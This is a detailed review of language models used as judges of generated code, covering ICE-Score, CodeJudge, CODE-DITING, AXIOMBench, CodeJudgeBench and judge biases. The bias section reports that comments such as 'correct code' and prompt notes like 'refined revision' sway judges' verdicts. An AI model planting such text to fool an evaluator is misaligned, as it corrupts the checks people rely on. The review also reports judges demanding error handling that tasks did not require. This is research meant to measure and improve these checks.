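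Now suppose the loop used `range(1, len(list))` and so skipped the first integer. The program needs only a slight change, so it should get a 3 on the usefulness scale. The correctness scale doesn't cover this case, because the program still returns the right sum for an empty list or a list that starts with 0, so it neither passes all possible tests nor fails all of them. A judge might reasonably give it a 1, 2 or 3 for correctness, while its test outcome is 0.

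Software then converts the model's answer into a number. If the answer is more than a bare number, the rules Zhuo prints look for lines containing the word "score" or the name of the criterion and take the most frequent number in them. If there is no number, the program gets a 1, or a 0 if the answer contains "N/A". A correct program therefore gets a low grade if the answer is unclear. Even a clear answer such as "On a scale of 0 to 4, the score is 3" would count as 0, because the rules skip the 4, which is followed by a comma, find one 0 and one 3, and take the first. Zhuo acknowledges that the rules may not be optimal but doesn't report how often they produce the wrong score.

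### Results on CoNaLa

Zhuo tested usefulness against the programmers' grades for CoNaLa, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. The table includes the best older metrics.

| Metric | Tau within tasks | Spearman within tasks | Pearson within tasks | Tau pooled | Spearman pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | .556 | .594 | .613 | .546 | .635 |
| ICE-Score with reference | .554 | .591 | .617 | .539 | .630 |
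| CodeBERTScore-F3 | .505 | .563 | .609 | .437 | .564 |
| CodeBERTScore-F1 | .500 | .556 | .609 | .464 | .595 |
| chrF | .458 | .515 | .570 | .449 | .578 |

ICE-Score leads on every measure, even without a reference solution. Its lead over CodeBERTScore within tasks is .051 on tau, .031 on Spearman and only .004 on Pearson, so the size of the lead depends heavily on the correlation coefficient. Zhuo calls the margin significant but reports no significance test.

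In the text, Zhuo also mislabels two of these results, giving .556 and .546 as Spearman correlations when the table lists both as tau. Zhuo adds that earlier metrics barely reach 0.5, which is true for tau but not for Spearman, where CodeBERTScore reaches .563 within tasks and .595 pooled. Readers who rely on the text might therefore underestimate the older metrics.

### Results on HumanEval

For functional correctness, Zhuo compared the grades with test outcomes in four languages. The paper twice lists five languages as "four", including C, for which it has no results. Within tasks, the correlations were:

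| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau: ICE-Score | .427 | .320 | .279 | .316 | .336 |
| Tau: ICE-Score with reference | .388 | .274 | .318 | .340 | .330 |
| Tau: best older metric | .358 | .174 | .276 | .226 | .253 |
| Spearman: ICE-Score | .442 | .326 | .282 | .321 | .343 |
| Spearman: ICE-Score with reference | .404 | .282 | .325 | .348 | .340 |
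| Spearman: best older metric | .426 | .208 | .327 | .267 | .299 |

The best older metric differs from column to column. It is CodeBLEU for the averages and for JavaScript, and METEOR in most other cases.

Both versions of ICE-Score have a higher tau than the older metrics in all four languages, although the reference-free version leads by only .003 in Python. Zhuo concludes that both versions consistently outperform the older metrics, but this isn't true of their Spearman correlations. In Python, reference-free ICE-Score is behind six of the eight older metrics, including plain BLEU at .297, and the version with a reference is slightly behind METEOR. In Java, four older metrics beat the version with a reference. The two coefficients disagree partly because ICE-Score's grades contain many ties, as the second section explains.

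ICE-Score's average therefore hides large differences between languages. It was far ahead of the older metrics in C++, partly because they did unusually badly there, and roughly level with them in Python, the language of the original benchmark.

### What the reference solution changed

Adding the reference solution made little difference to the average within tasks but a large one when Zhuo pooled all the programs:

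| Language | Tau within tasks, without → with reference | Tau pooled, without → with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Java | .427 → .388 | .330 → .412 |
| C++ | .320 → .274 | .313 → .367 |
| Python | .279 → .318 | .294 → .425 |
| JavaScript | .316 → .340 | .315 → .432 |
| Average | .336 → .330 | .313 → .409 |

When given the reference, ICE-Score had the highest pooled correlation in every language, on both tau and Spearman. Without it, its pooled Spearman correlation in Python was .298, lower than that of any older metric.

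A likely explanation is that the reference helps the judge most with errors common to a task's programs. Suppose all 20 programs for a hard task fail to handle the same condition in the description. Without a reference, the judge may miss the error and give every program a 4, while a reference that handles the condition may lead it to give them all a 0. This improves the pooled correlation because the 20 wrong programs drop below the correct programs for other tasks. It doesn't change the average within-task correlation, which excludes tasks where every program fails. Even when some programs pass, a reference that raises or lowers all the grades for a task together doesn't change their order.

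On tasks with both passing and failing programs, a reference could also mislead the judge into marking down a correct program that takes a different approach. Zhuo similarly suggests that some of the reference code may be biased. The published correlations don't separate the contribution of each effect. Comparing the judge's average grade for each task with the share of programs that passed would help do so.

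The reference's effect in a single language may not be stable either. In Zhuo's within-task results, including the reference lowered tau in Java and raised it in Python. *CodeJudge* (2024), a later paper on LLM judges, reports reruns of ICE-Score with the opposite result in both languages.

### Step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4

Zhuo tried two ways to improve the judge, but only on CoNaLa because of limited resources. The first was to end the prompt with "Step-by-step Evaluation:" so that the model would write out its reasoning before the grade. The second was to replace GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

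| Judge | Tau within tasks | Tau pooled | Pearson pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .556 | .546 | .649 |
| GPT-3.5 with reference | .554 | .539 | .661 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | .561 | .579 | .703 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step, with reference | .571 | .583 | .712 |
| GPT-4 | .612 | .592 | .720 |
| GPT-4 with reference | .592 | .632 | .744 |

Reasoning barely improved the ranking of answers to the same question, raising tau by .005 without a reference and .017 with one. It helped more when Zhuo pooled answers across questions, so its main effect may have been to make the model apply the scale more consistently from one question to the next. The evidence is weak for Zhuo's other conclusion, that reasoning lets the model use the reference, because adding the reference raised the step-by-step judge's correlation by only .010 within questions and .004 when pooled.

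GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every measure, even without written reasoning. Zhuo writes that a more capable model can "guarantee" better results than step-by-step prompting, which is too strong for one comparison on one dataset. Zhuo didn't test GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning.

On CoNaLa, giving GPT-4 the reference lowered tau within tasks but raised it when all tasks were pooled, as on HumanEval. This supports the idea that a reference mainly makes grades comparable between tasks. GPT-3.5 without step-by-step reasoning showed no such gain, perhaps because CoNaLa answers are so short that the model could usually judge them from the question alone.

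One of the GPT-4 results looks like a misprint. Without a reference, GPT-4's Spearman correlation within tasks is .611, slightly below its tau of .612. For every other metric and version in the CoNaLa tables, Spearman within tasks is at least .036 higher than tau. GPT-4's Spearman correlation within tasks is .634 with a reference, but if .611 is a mistake, the reference may not have improved it.

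### Had the judge seen the data before?

An LLM might have seen the benchmark during training, a problem called data contamination. Zhuo argues that this had minimal impact on ICE-Score. According to Zhuo's table, only the original CoNaLa (2018) and the Python version of HumanEval (2021) were old enough for GPT-3.5 to have seen them. The programmers' grades, the translated tasks and the programs to be graded all date from 2023. Zhuo considers G-Eval more exposed because its human ratings were public before 2021.

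This is a reasonable argument that the judge hadn't memorised the grades or test results, although some of the dates it uses are too late. Evtikhiev and colleagues described their grading study in 2022, and Cassano and colleagues had also translated HumanEval by then.

The argument doesn't rule out a less direct form of contamination. If a judge model has memorized the solution to a task, it has something close to a reference solution even when the prompt doesn't include one. Translating the task does little to prevent this, because the Java version has the same description and usually the same solution method as the Python version. ICE-Score might therefore do worse on a company's own unpublished tasks, where a reference-free metric would be most useful.

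The results show no obvious sign that GPT-3.5 benefited from having seen the solutions in training. It was most likely to have seen the Python solutions, yet reference-free ICE-Score had its lowest correlations in Python. Adding the reference also raised the pooled tau most in Python, which would be surprising if the model had already memorized the solutions well. This evidence is weak, because the languages also differ in the programs Codex wrote and in how many of them passed. A better test would use tasks written after the judge's training cutoff.

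### What was established in 2023 and what remained untested

Zhuo showed that a general-purpose model could grade short programs with only a page of instructions, no reference solution and no training on labelled code. Its grades matched human ratings and test results about as well as the best overlap and embedding metrics did, and sometimes clearly better. Zhuo did not compare it with a trained metric such as CodeScore or test an open-source model as the judge.

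Zhuo tested usefulness only on CoNaLa and correctness only on HumanEval, so it is unclear whether the detailed correctness instructions helped, or whether the usefulness prompt would have predicted test outcomes just as well. GPT-4 and step-by-step reasoning improved agreement with programmers' opinions, but Zhuo didn't check whether they also improved agreement with test outcomes.

Zhuo also did not compare different wordings of the prompt, and finding one that works can take some effort. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested several wordings on obvious mistakes, such as a method that multiplies two numbers when it should add them, until eight LLMs gave mostly meaningful answers.

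ICE-Score asks the LLM judge for a grade directly, but there are other ways to use one. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) suggests asking whether the program is functionally equivalent to the reference solution, and combines several such strategies.

The most important omission for somebody who wants to accept or reject programs is the error rate. Zhuo reports correlations, but not how many programs graded 4 failed their tests or how many correct programs received a lower grade.

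## Later language-model judges and how well they grade

ICE-Score prompts the model once and uses the grade it returns. Later judges add steps before grading, such as writing an analysis, reasoning at length or running the program.

### CodeJudge: analysis before the verdict

*CodeJudge*, which Weixi Tong and Tianyi Zhang published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024, describes two methods. One produces a yes/no verdict with two prompts. In response to the first, the model identifies what the task requires, examines the program's logic and reports any requirement that the program doesn't meet. The second prompt contains only this analysis, and the model answers whether the program is correct according to it.

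Tong and Zhang compared this method with ICE-Score and a direct yes/no question, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. HumanEval-X has introductory tasks, the APPS sample has 100 competition problems, and BigCodeBench has Python tasks that call functions from many libraries. For ICE-Score, they counted only a grade of 4 as a yes. Each cell in the table shows accuracy with and without a reference solution.

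| Method | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 76% / 65% | 53% / 40% | 66% / 42% |
| ICE-Score | 71% / 62% | 60% / 52% | 67% / 46% |
| CodeJudge | 81% / 73% | 68% / 57% | 75% / 55% |

CodeJudge was the most accurate in every column, but without a reference it did little better than chance on the two harder datasets. On HumanEval-X, even the direct question was more accurate than ICE-Score.

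Adding an instruction to reason step by step lowered CodeJudge's accuracy on HumanEval-X by about three points. Sometimes the model began with a wrong verdict and then invented evidence for it. Other times it wrote a corrected version of the program, and the second step judged that version instead of the original. Tong and Zhang also read 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts. In 53% the model had misunderstood the code, in 26% it had misunderstood the task, and in 21% it had faulted the code for lacking error handling that the task didn't require.

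### A fault score worked through

CodeJudge's other method measures how far a program is from what the user wanted. The model lists the program's faults with a severity for each, and a formula turns the list into a score:

| Severity | Examples | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | missing import, inefficient code | 0 |
| Small | edge case not handled | 5 |
| Major | logic error | 50 |
| Fatal | undefined function, unfinished code | 100 |

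$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{5\,n_{\text{small}} + 50\,n_{\text{major}} + 100\,n_{\text{fatal}}}{100}\right)$$

Here each n is the number of faults of that severity. In one of Tong and Zhang's examples, the task is to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, so that "hello world" becomes "ehllo dlorw". A model writes:

```python
def anti_shuffle(s):
    return ' '.join([
        sorted(list(i))
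        for i in s.split(' ')
    ])
```

`sorted` returns a list of letters, and the program never joins them back into a word. The program loses 50 points for this one logic error, so its score is 1 − 50/100 = 0.50, the value that Tong and Zhang report. (Their printed formula has a sign error and would give 1.5.) A correct program with a different structure gets 1.00, while ICE-Score with a reference gives both programs a 3.

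A score of 0.50 is reasonable for a program that needs one small repair, but this program raises an error on every input because Python's `join` accepts only strings. A program that misses one edge case would score 0.95, and one that lacks an import would score 1.00, though either could fail its tests. The score is therefore a better measure of usefulness than of correctness.

Tong and Zhang used it only on CoNaLa, where programmers had graded usefulness. With GPT-3.5 and no reference solution, its tau was .538, compared with .499 for CodeBERTScore. The Spearman correlations were almost equal, at .562 and .558.

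### Reasoning models and CODE-DITING

Reasoning models are LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *CODE-DITING* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models still benefit from elaborate prompts. The judges graded 2,952 programs written by small Qwen and DeepSeek code models, without seeing a reference solution. The table shows accuracy averaged over three datasets.

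| Judge | Direct question | Step by step | ICE-Score | CodeJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 80% | 78% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 76% | 71% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83% | 82% | 83% | 81% |

GPT-4o gained more than ten points from a better prompt, while DeepSeek-R1 did best with the direct question. Giving every program the more common verdict in its dataset would have been right 67% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was hardly useful here with any prompt. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also describes LLM judges as sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt.

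DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so running it on every program takes a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues used it to train smaller judges instead. They had it judge programs with known test results, and kept its reasoning only where the verdict matched the tests and another model found no flaws in the logic. They then fine-tuned models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 17,000 of these examples. The resulting models, called CODE-DITING, judge each program seven times and return the majority verdict.

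If each verdict were right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority would be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}$$

If each of seven independent votes is right with probability 0.75, the majority is right 93% of the time. In practice the gain must be smaller, because a model that judges a program wrongly once will often do so again. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 81% with seven votes. Independent votes would need to be right only 65% of the time to match that, which is below the 74% the same model scored before fine-tuning.

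CODE-DITING scores 81%, two points below DeepSeek-R1 and one point above GPT-4o, and takes about two seconds per program on one consumer graphics card. Yang and colleagues also report a higher Matthews correlation (MCC) for CODE-DITING than for GPT-4o, .565 to .497, but this lead seems to come from a misprint. For all four GPT-4o prompts, the MCC printed for BigCodeBench is exactly 1 minus the accuracy. The accuracy and F1 score of GPT-4o's best prompt imply an MCC of .44 to .51 on that benchmark, not the printed .29. With that correction, the two judges would have about the same average MCC.

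### Searching over checks and imagining the tests

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to a judge's reasoning. It splits the question of whether a program is correct into yes/no checks, each examining one aspect of the program. A path through the tree is a sequence of these checks, and its verdict combines the majority of their answers with an overall assessment.

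To choose the next check, the search combines the model's own opinion with a standard formula:

$$\frac{Q}{N} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Q is the total reward from paths through this check, N is how often the search has tried it, and N_parent is how often the search has reached this point in the tree. The first term favours checks that have worked well, and the second favours checks that the search has rarely tried. Suppose α is 1 and the search has reached this point five times, trying check A four times for a total reward of 3 and check B once for no reward. A scores 0.75 + 0.63 = 1.38 and B scores 1.27, so the search picks A. If that try brings no reward, A's score falls to 1.20 and B's rises to 1.34, so the search tries B next.

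The rewards come from simulated tests, so the program is never run. GPT-4o writes test cases from the task description in advance. The judge model then traces the program line by line and predicts its output for each test input. A path earns a reward if its verdict agrees with the simulated result.

On the 100 APPS problems, this raised the accuracy of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 41% to 80%. Wang, Ji and colleagues measured what each part contributed:

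| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct question | 41% |
| Majority vote over all checks | 54% |
| Tree search, rewards from the model's self-agreement | 65% |
| Tree search, rewards from simulated tests | 78% |
| The same, with the model's opinion on the next check | 80% |

Simulated tests added 13 points over a simpler reward. They were less useful without the search, since GPT-4o was right only 55% of the time when it relied on test cases alone.

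The 80% is slightly above OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini (78%) and o1-preview (75%), but with 100 problems each figure has a standard error of about four points. The small model also used GPT-4o's tests. GPT-4o-mini, a better base model, gained much less, going from 85% to 87% on HumanEval-X, where o1-mini reached 92% without any search. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that superficial features of code still biased judges even when they wrote test cases, without running them, before scoring.

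### Juries and judges that run code

*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* introduces a method first called SWE-Judge and later SE-Jury. The method defines five judging strategies and selects a team of them to grade each output. A strategy that suits program repair may work poorly for code summaries, so a fixed team could be worse than a selected one. The evidence for the method is its agreement with human ratings.

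CodeVisionary is an agent, meaning that the LLM decides which tools to use and acts on the results. It gathers information about the program and can run it. Several LLM judges then discuss the findings and agree on a grade. Like the evaluator in *The Verification Horizon*, it works without an existing test suite but needs a safe environment to run the code.

### AXIOMBench: programs with known damage

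Most benchmarks for code judges use programs that LLMs wrote freely, so most of the programs may be good and few of them bad in interesting ways. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead damaged correct programs by controlled amounts. Their benchmark, AXIOMBench, first appeared in December 2025. It contains 1,962 programs in Python, Java and C++, graded by the repair they need:

| Grade | Does it work? | Repair needed |
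|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes | none |
| 4 | yes | small changes to improve code quality |
| 3 | yes | major restructuring to improve code quality |
| 2 | no | small changes to make it work |
| 1 | no | major restructuring to make it work |
| 0 | no | rewriting is quicker |

The team started with solutions to difficult tasks from four existing benchmarks. An LLM then applied one or more of 45 rules, each of which caps the program's grade. Replacing clear names with single letters caps it at 4, merging helper functions into one long function at 3, introducing an off-by-one error at 2, and removing the condition that stops a recursion at 1. The lowest cap becomes the target grade.

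In one example, a C++ function should extract the digits from a phone number. The damaged version converts the text to a number before removing the non-digit characters, so it fails on ordinary input. One local change would fix it, so its grade is 2.

Tests confirmed that programs meant for grades 3 to 5 still worked and that those meant for 1 and 2 didn't. For grade 0, the team paired programs with unrelated tasks. A programmer with 14 years of experience then reviewed all the programs in about 14 hours, or 25 seconds each, and left 73% of the target grades unchanged. The reviewer could work this fast because they saw the test results, the rules applied and a comparison with the undamaged version. Two other experts checked a tenth of the programs, and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of .97). If these experts had the same information, their agreement is weak evidence of how consistently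 people would grade the programs without it.

### Good at ranking, poor at grading

The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also helped create the damaged programs. In this study CodeJudge produced its list of faults as usual, but the model then assigned a grade itself, so the results don't test the penalty formula. The last three columns leave out the 330 programs with grade 0.

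| Metric | Spearman, all programs | Spearman, grades 1–5 | Alpha, grades 1–5 | Average grade, grades 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | .46 | .13 | .13 | 3.10 |
| CodeBLEU | .44 | .11 | .10 | 2.81 |
| ICE-Score, DeepSeek | .65 | .40 | .32 | 2.36 |
| ICE-Score, Gemini | .60 | .41 | .20 | 1.81 |
| CodeJudge, DeepSeek | .62 | .34 | .05 | 1.71 |
| CodeJudge, Gemini | .61 | .33 | −.09 | 1.39 |
| CodeVisionary, DeepSeek | .61 | .49 | .20 | 1.58 |
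| CodeVisionary, Gemini | .63 | .40 | .16 | 1.74 |
| Correct grades | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.94 |

Without the mismatched programs, the overlap metrics have almost nothing left, while the LLM judges still rank programs moderately well.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how closely the grades themselves agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Suppose the correct grades of three programs are 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives 1, 2 and 3. The judge ranks the programs correctly, so the Spearman correlation is 1. But every grade is two points too low, and alpha, calculated from squared differences, is 0.

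The judges made this kind of mistake on AXIOMBench, where their average grades were 20% to 53% below the correct average. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful encourages them to find faults, which would fit CodeJudge's unnecessary demands for error handling. A team that accepted only programs graded 3 or higher would probably reject many that work, so it would need to set the cut-off using its own tested programs.

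Compared with ICE-Score, CodeVisionary improved DeepSeek's ranking from .40 to .49 but lowered alpha from .32 to .20. It was also less repeatable. When the team graded the same programs five times with Gemini, alpha between the runs was .87 for ICE-Score, .74 for CodeJudge and .52 for CodeVisionary. The correlation for the whole dataset hardly changed between runs, so the instability matters mainly to anyone relying on a single program's grade.

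### What running the program improved

Wang, Wang and colleagues also turned the grades into four yes/no questions and calculated the MCC for each:

| Question | LLM judges | Overlap metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program useless for the task? | mostly above .75 | below .51 |
| Does it work? | .35 to .40 for ICE-Score | lower |
| If it works, is its code quality perfect? | .05 to .15 | .25 to .33 |
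| Does the repair require major restructuring? | at most .10 | at most .10 |

CodeVisionary's MCC for judging whether a program works was 17% higher, in relative terms, than ICE-Score's with DeepSeek and 21% higher with Gemini. The team attributes these gains to CodeVisionary's ability to run the code. Even the higher scores were below .5. An agent that runs a program still has to choose inputs that expose the error and determine the correct output.

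The benchmark's design may explain the overlap metrics' surprising lead on code quality. Programs with grades 3 and 4 are damaged copies, and many of the best programs are the reference solutions themselves or rewrites of them, so distance from the reference is a sign of damage. The lead might disappear with independently written programs, because a well-written one could look nothing like the reference. The LLM judges' low scores are harder to explain away, since the judges could barely tell clean code from code that had been deliberately made worse.

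### CodeJudgeBench: a good and a bad answer

A judge that grades too low can still choose the better of two programs. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,352 pairs of answers to programming-contest problems, each pair with one correct answer and one incorrect answer. The set has 2,103 pairs of programs, 2,409 pairs of repairs to a faulty program, and 840 pairs of test cases, where the judge picks the right expected output. Judges saw every pair in both orders, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

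| Judge | Reasoning model? | Programs | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 82% | 85% | 79% | 82% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | yes | 79% | 83% | 77% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 77% | 78% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 71% | 72% | 54% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 58% | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| Self-Taught-70B | no | 57% | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | no | 58% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

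Whether a judge is a reasoning model matters more than its size. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, did better than Self-Taught-70B, which Meta had trained specifically as a judge. AceCodeRM, a metric trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs by GPT-4o, was close to guessing on these newer programs.

Specialised training didn't help reasoning models here either. RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model tuned for judging, averaged 63%, against 72% for the general-purpose Qwen3-32B. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data contained too little code. CODE-DITING's better results would fit this explanation, since all its training examples were about code.

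Grading two programs separately was less accurate than comparing them directly. When Qwen3-32B graded programs from 1 to 5, it gave the correct program the higher grade in 39% of pairs, the wrong program the higher grade in 11%, and both the same grade in 49%. Counting half of the ties as correct gives an accuracy of 64%, compared with 75% when the model saw both programs together. However, changing the order of the two programs in a direct comparison shifted accuracy by up to 14 points.

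A judge's accuracy also varies with which model wrote the programs. Average accuracy across twelve judges was 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because a pair exists only if the model solved the problem on one attempt and failed on another, and the problems that meet this condition are harder for a stronger model.

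Jiang and colleagues tested whether a judge could pick a correct program from five attempts at the same problem. They counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 82% of cases when Claude had written the programs, but in only 42% when Gemini had written them itself.

### Results that rest on replaced models

Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 were the newest models in the 2025 version of CodeJudgeBench. In the version published at the conference ACL in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues (2026) again covered 26 models and added tests with renamed variables and misleading comments. Companies have since released successors to these models, as they have to most of the judges in this section:

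| Study | Main judge models |
|---|---|
| CodeJudge | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 |
| CODE-DITING | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
| MCTS-Judge | GPT-4o-mini, o1, small open models |
| AXIOMBench | DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| CodeJudgeBench, 2025 | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 |

Some papers' findings about which model judges best are now outdated. *On the Effectiveness of LLM as a judge for Code Generation* compared eight LLMs on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions, and GPT-4-turbo judged best. *CodeJudge-Eval* (2024) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of only about 50 out of 100 on its easiest judging tasks, and that a model that could solve a problem might still misjudge other solutions to it.

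Accuracy has risen quickly since then. On the same CodeJudgeBench pairs, Claude Sonnet rose from 59% in version 3.5 to 68% in version 3.7 and 80% in version 4. Current models would probably do better on those pairs. It is less clear how well they judge current programs, whose remaining errors may be harder to find.

### When a team of judges has no evidence

Dividing the work among several agents can make a judge much worse. In *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (September 2026), Aly, Assaf and Kobti tested MARCH, a published system for checking LLM answers, on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. One agent assesses a program, another turns the assessment into a list of claims, and a third checks each claim without seeing the original reasoning. The system then picks the program for which more of the claims pass the check.

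With Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in all the roles, MARCH chose the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons. The same models reached 73.4% when asked directly. MARCH scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it usually declared a tie, which counted as a failure. No step produced an error that would have warned a user.

Aly and colleagues argue that evidence must be independent of the answer under review and must differ between the two candidates. MARCH often met neither condition. Its checking agent saw only the task and the program, and it agreed with 81% of the claims. The claims were also often the same for both programs. For example, "The function returns a list" would be true of a correct sorting program and of one that sorts in the wrong direction.

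This second problem can be detected before any checking, so the team made the system decline to answer whenever the claims were identical. The system then answered half of the comparisons and got 36.9% of those right, which is nearly double the original accuracy but about half that of the direct question.

The two conditions also help explain why running code is useful. If the two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one of them is wrong, and this evidence doesn't depend on any agent's reading of the code. The judge then only has to work out the right answer for that input, which is often easier than checking the whole program.

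## Biases in language-model judges of code

Some of an LLM judge's errors are random, but others are biases, in which a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a comment in the code or the order of two answers, pushes the verdict in a predictable direction. To measure a bias, researchers change only that feature, keep the program's behaviour the same, and count how many verdicts change.

### Comments, names and unused code

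Moon and colleagues took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages, each with one correct and one wrong human solution, and removed all comments from the solutions. They then made one change at a time and asked six LLMs whether each program was correct. The table covers Python and four of the judges. Each cell gives the share of correct programs accepted, then the share of wrong ones accepted.

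| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 37% | 80% / 37% | 64% / 19% | 49% / 17% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92% / 49% | 88% / 48% | 83% / 35% | 83% / 42% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87% / 45% | 84% / 48% | 73% / 31% | 50% / 18% |
| Comment that the author is a beginner | 80% / 29% | 76% / 32% | 53% / 13% | 50% / 15% |
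| Comments that misdescribe the task | 61% / 18% | 69% / 24% | 49% / 15% | 25% / 7% |

The two shares nearly always move together, so the changes make a judge more or less likely to accept a program, whether or not it is correct. This can raise accuracy without making the judge better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones. Llama's accuracy rose from 66% to 71% with the "correct code" comment because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment made it more lenient.

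Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest negative effect, and the larger models were more susceptible. Averaged across languages, these comments changed acceptance by 21 points for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19 for Llama 70B and 12 for Llama 8B. A human reviewer might also object to a false comment, but the program still does what the task asks.

Random variable names of two letters or more made Gemini a more lenient judge, even though such names make code harder for people to read. One-letter names made it stricter. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's acceptance rate from 80% to 89% for correct programs and from 37% to 53% for wrong ones. The eight functions made the average program more than five times as long, so length alone may explain the change.

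### Notes about the answers, and their order

*Bias in the Loop* tested whether remarks in the prompt influence a judge choosing between two answers. The pairs came from CodeJudgeBench and covered programs, repairs and test cases. Each prompt included a short note about both answers, for example that the first was a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The note stayed the same whether or not the first answer was correct.

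The table gives accuracy on pairs of programs, both when the correct program comes first and when it comes second. To save money, the researchers ran GPT only on pairs with the correct program first. The paper doesn't name the GPT version.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Qwen3-4B | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% / 44% | 68% / 75% | 80% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 93% / 8% | 76% / 67% | 89% |
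| Refined revision | 87% / 17% | 77% / 65% | 89% |
| Extended, highly detailed response | 30% / 72% | 58% / 80% | 70% |

With the note about tone, Qwen2.5-Coder chose the first answer 92% of the time. This was the largest shift for any judge, but the model's accuracy, averaged over both positions, was only 53% even without a note. It fell to 50% with the note.

Qwen3-4B was better at telling the programs apart, but the notes about tone and revision still shifted its choices toward the first answer by about nine points. Its average accuracy stayed between 71% and 72% because the notes raised accuracy when the correct answer came first and lowered it by about as much when it came second. These figures exclude about half of the program pairs, for which Qwen3-4B never gave a valid verdict.

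GPT's rise from 80% to 89% is hard to interpret, because a judge that simply believed the note would also improve when the correct answer always comes first. The drops are clearer evidence of sensitivity. On test cases, a note that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia lowered GPT's accuracy from 77% to 61%. (The paper's introduction gives 62.5%, which its results table lists for a different note, one naming a well-known model as the author.)

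Such notes affect the verdict most when the judge is uncertain. On one hard problem, Qwen2.5-Coder gave the correct first answer a probability of 0.01 without a note and 0.71 with the note about tone. On an easy problem, the probability was 1.0 with or without the note.

Even without notes, Qwen2.5-Coder favoured the first answer and Qwen3-4B the second. The usual check for this bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and keep only verdicts that pick the same program both times. Suppose a judge recognises the correct program in 60% of pairs and picks the first one in the rest. It will always be right when the correct program comes first and right 60% of the time when it comes second, for an average accuracy of 80%. When it sees each pair in both orders, its verdict changes in 40% of pairs and is correct both times in the remaining 60%.

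*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 13 judges that had to predict which of two code suggestions a developer had preferred. For suggested completions, GPT-5 was right in 62.7% of the cases where its verdict was consistent but in only 54.2% of all cases, which implies that it gave no consistent verdict for about 14% of pairs. For edits to existing code, the share was 24%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shares were 18% for completions and 28% for edits. Many of these pairs were probably hard to judge, because developers' preferences often depend on small differences.

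Swapping the order of the two programs detects only position bias. If a label such as "refined revision" stays with the same program in both orders, a judge that is biased by the label will give the same wrong verdict twice and pass the check.

### Who wrote the program

In the code-generation half of *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the eight LLM judges had generated most of the programs they evaluated. Human developers wrote 184 of the 1,405 Java methods and 190 of the 1,281 Python functions. The judges received the task description and function signature but no reference solution.

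Even GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight judges, rejected 28% of the correct Java methods and accepted 50% of the wrong ones. In Python it rejected 54% of the correct functions and accepted 35% of the wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The smallest judge, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 82% of the correct Java methods and 79% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

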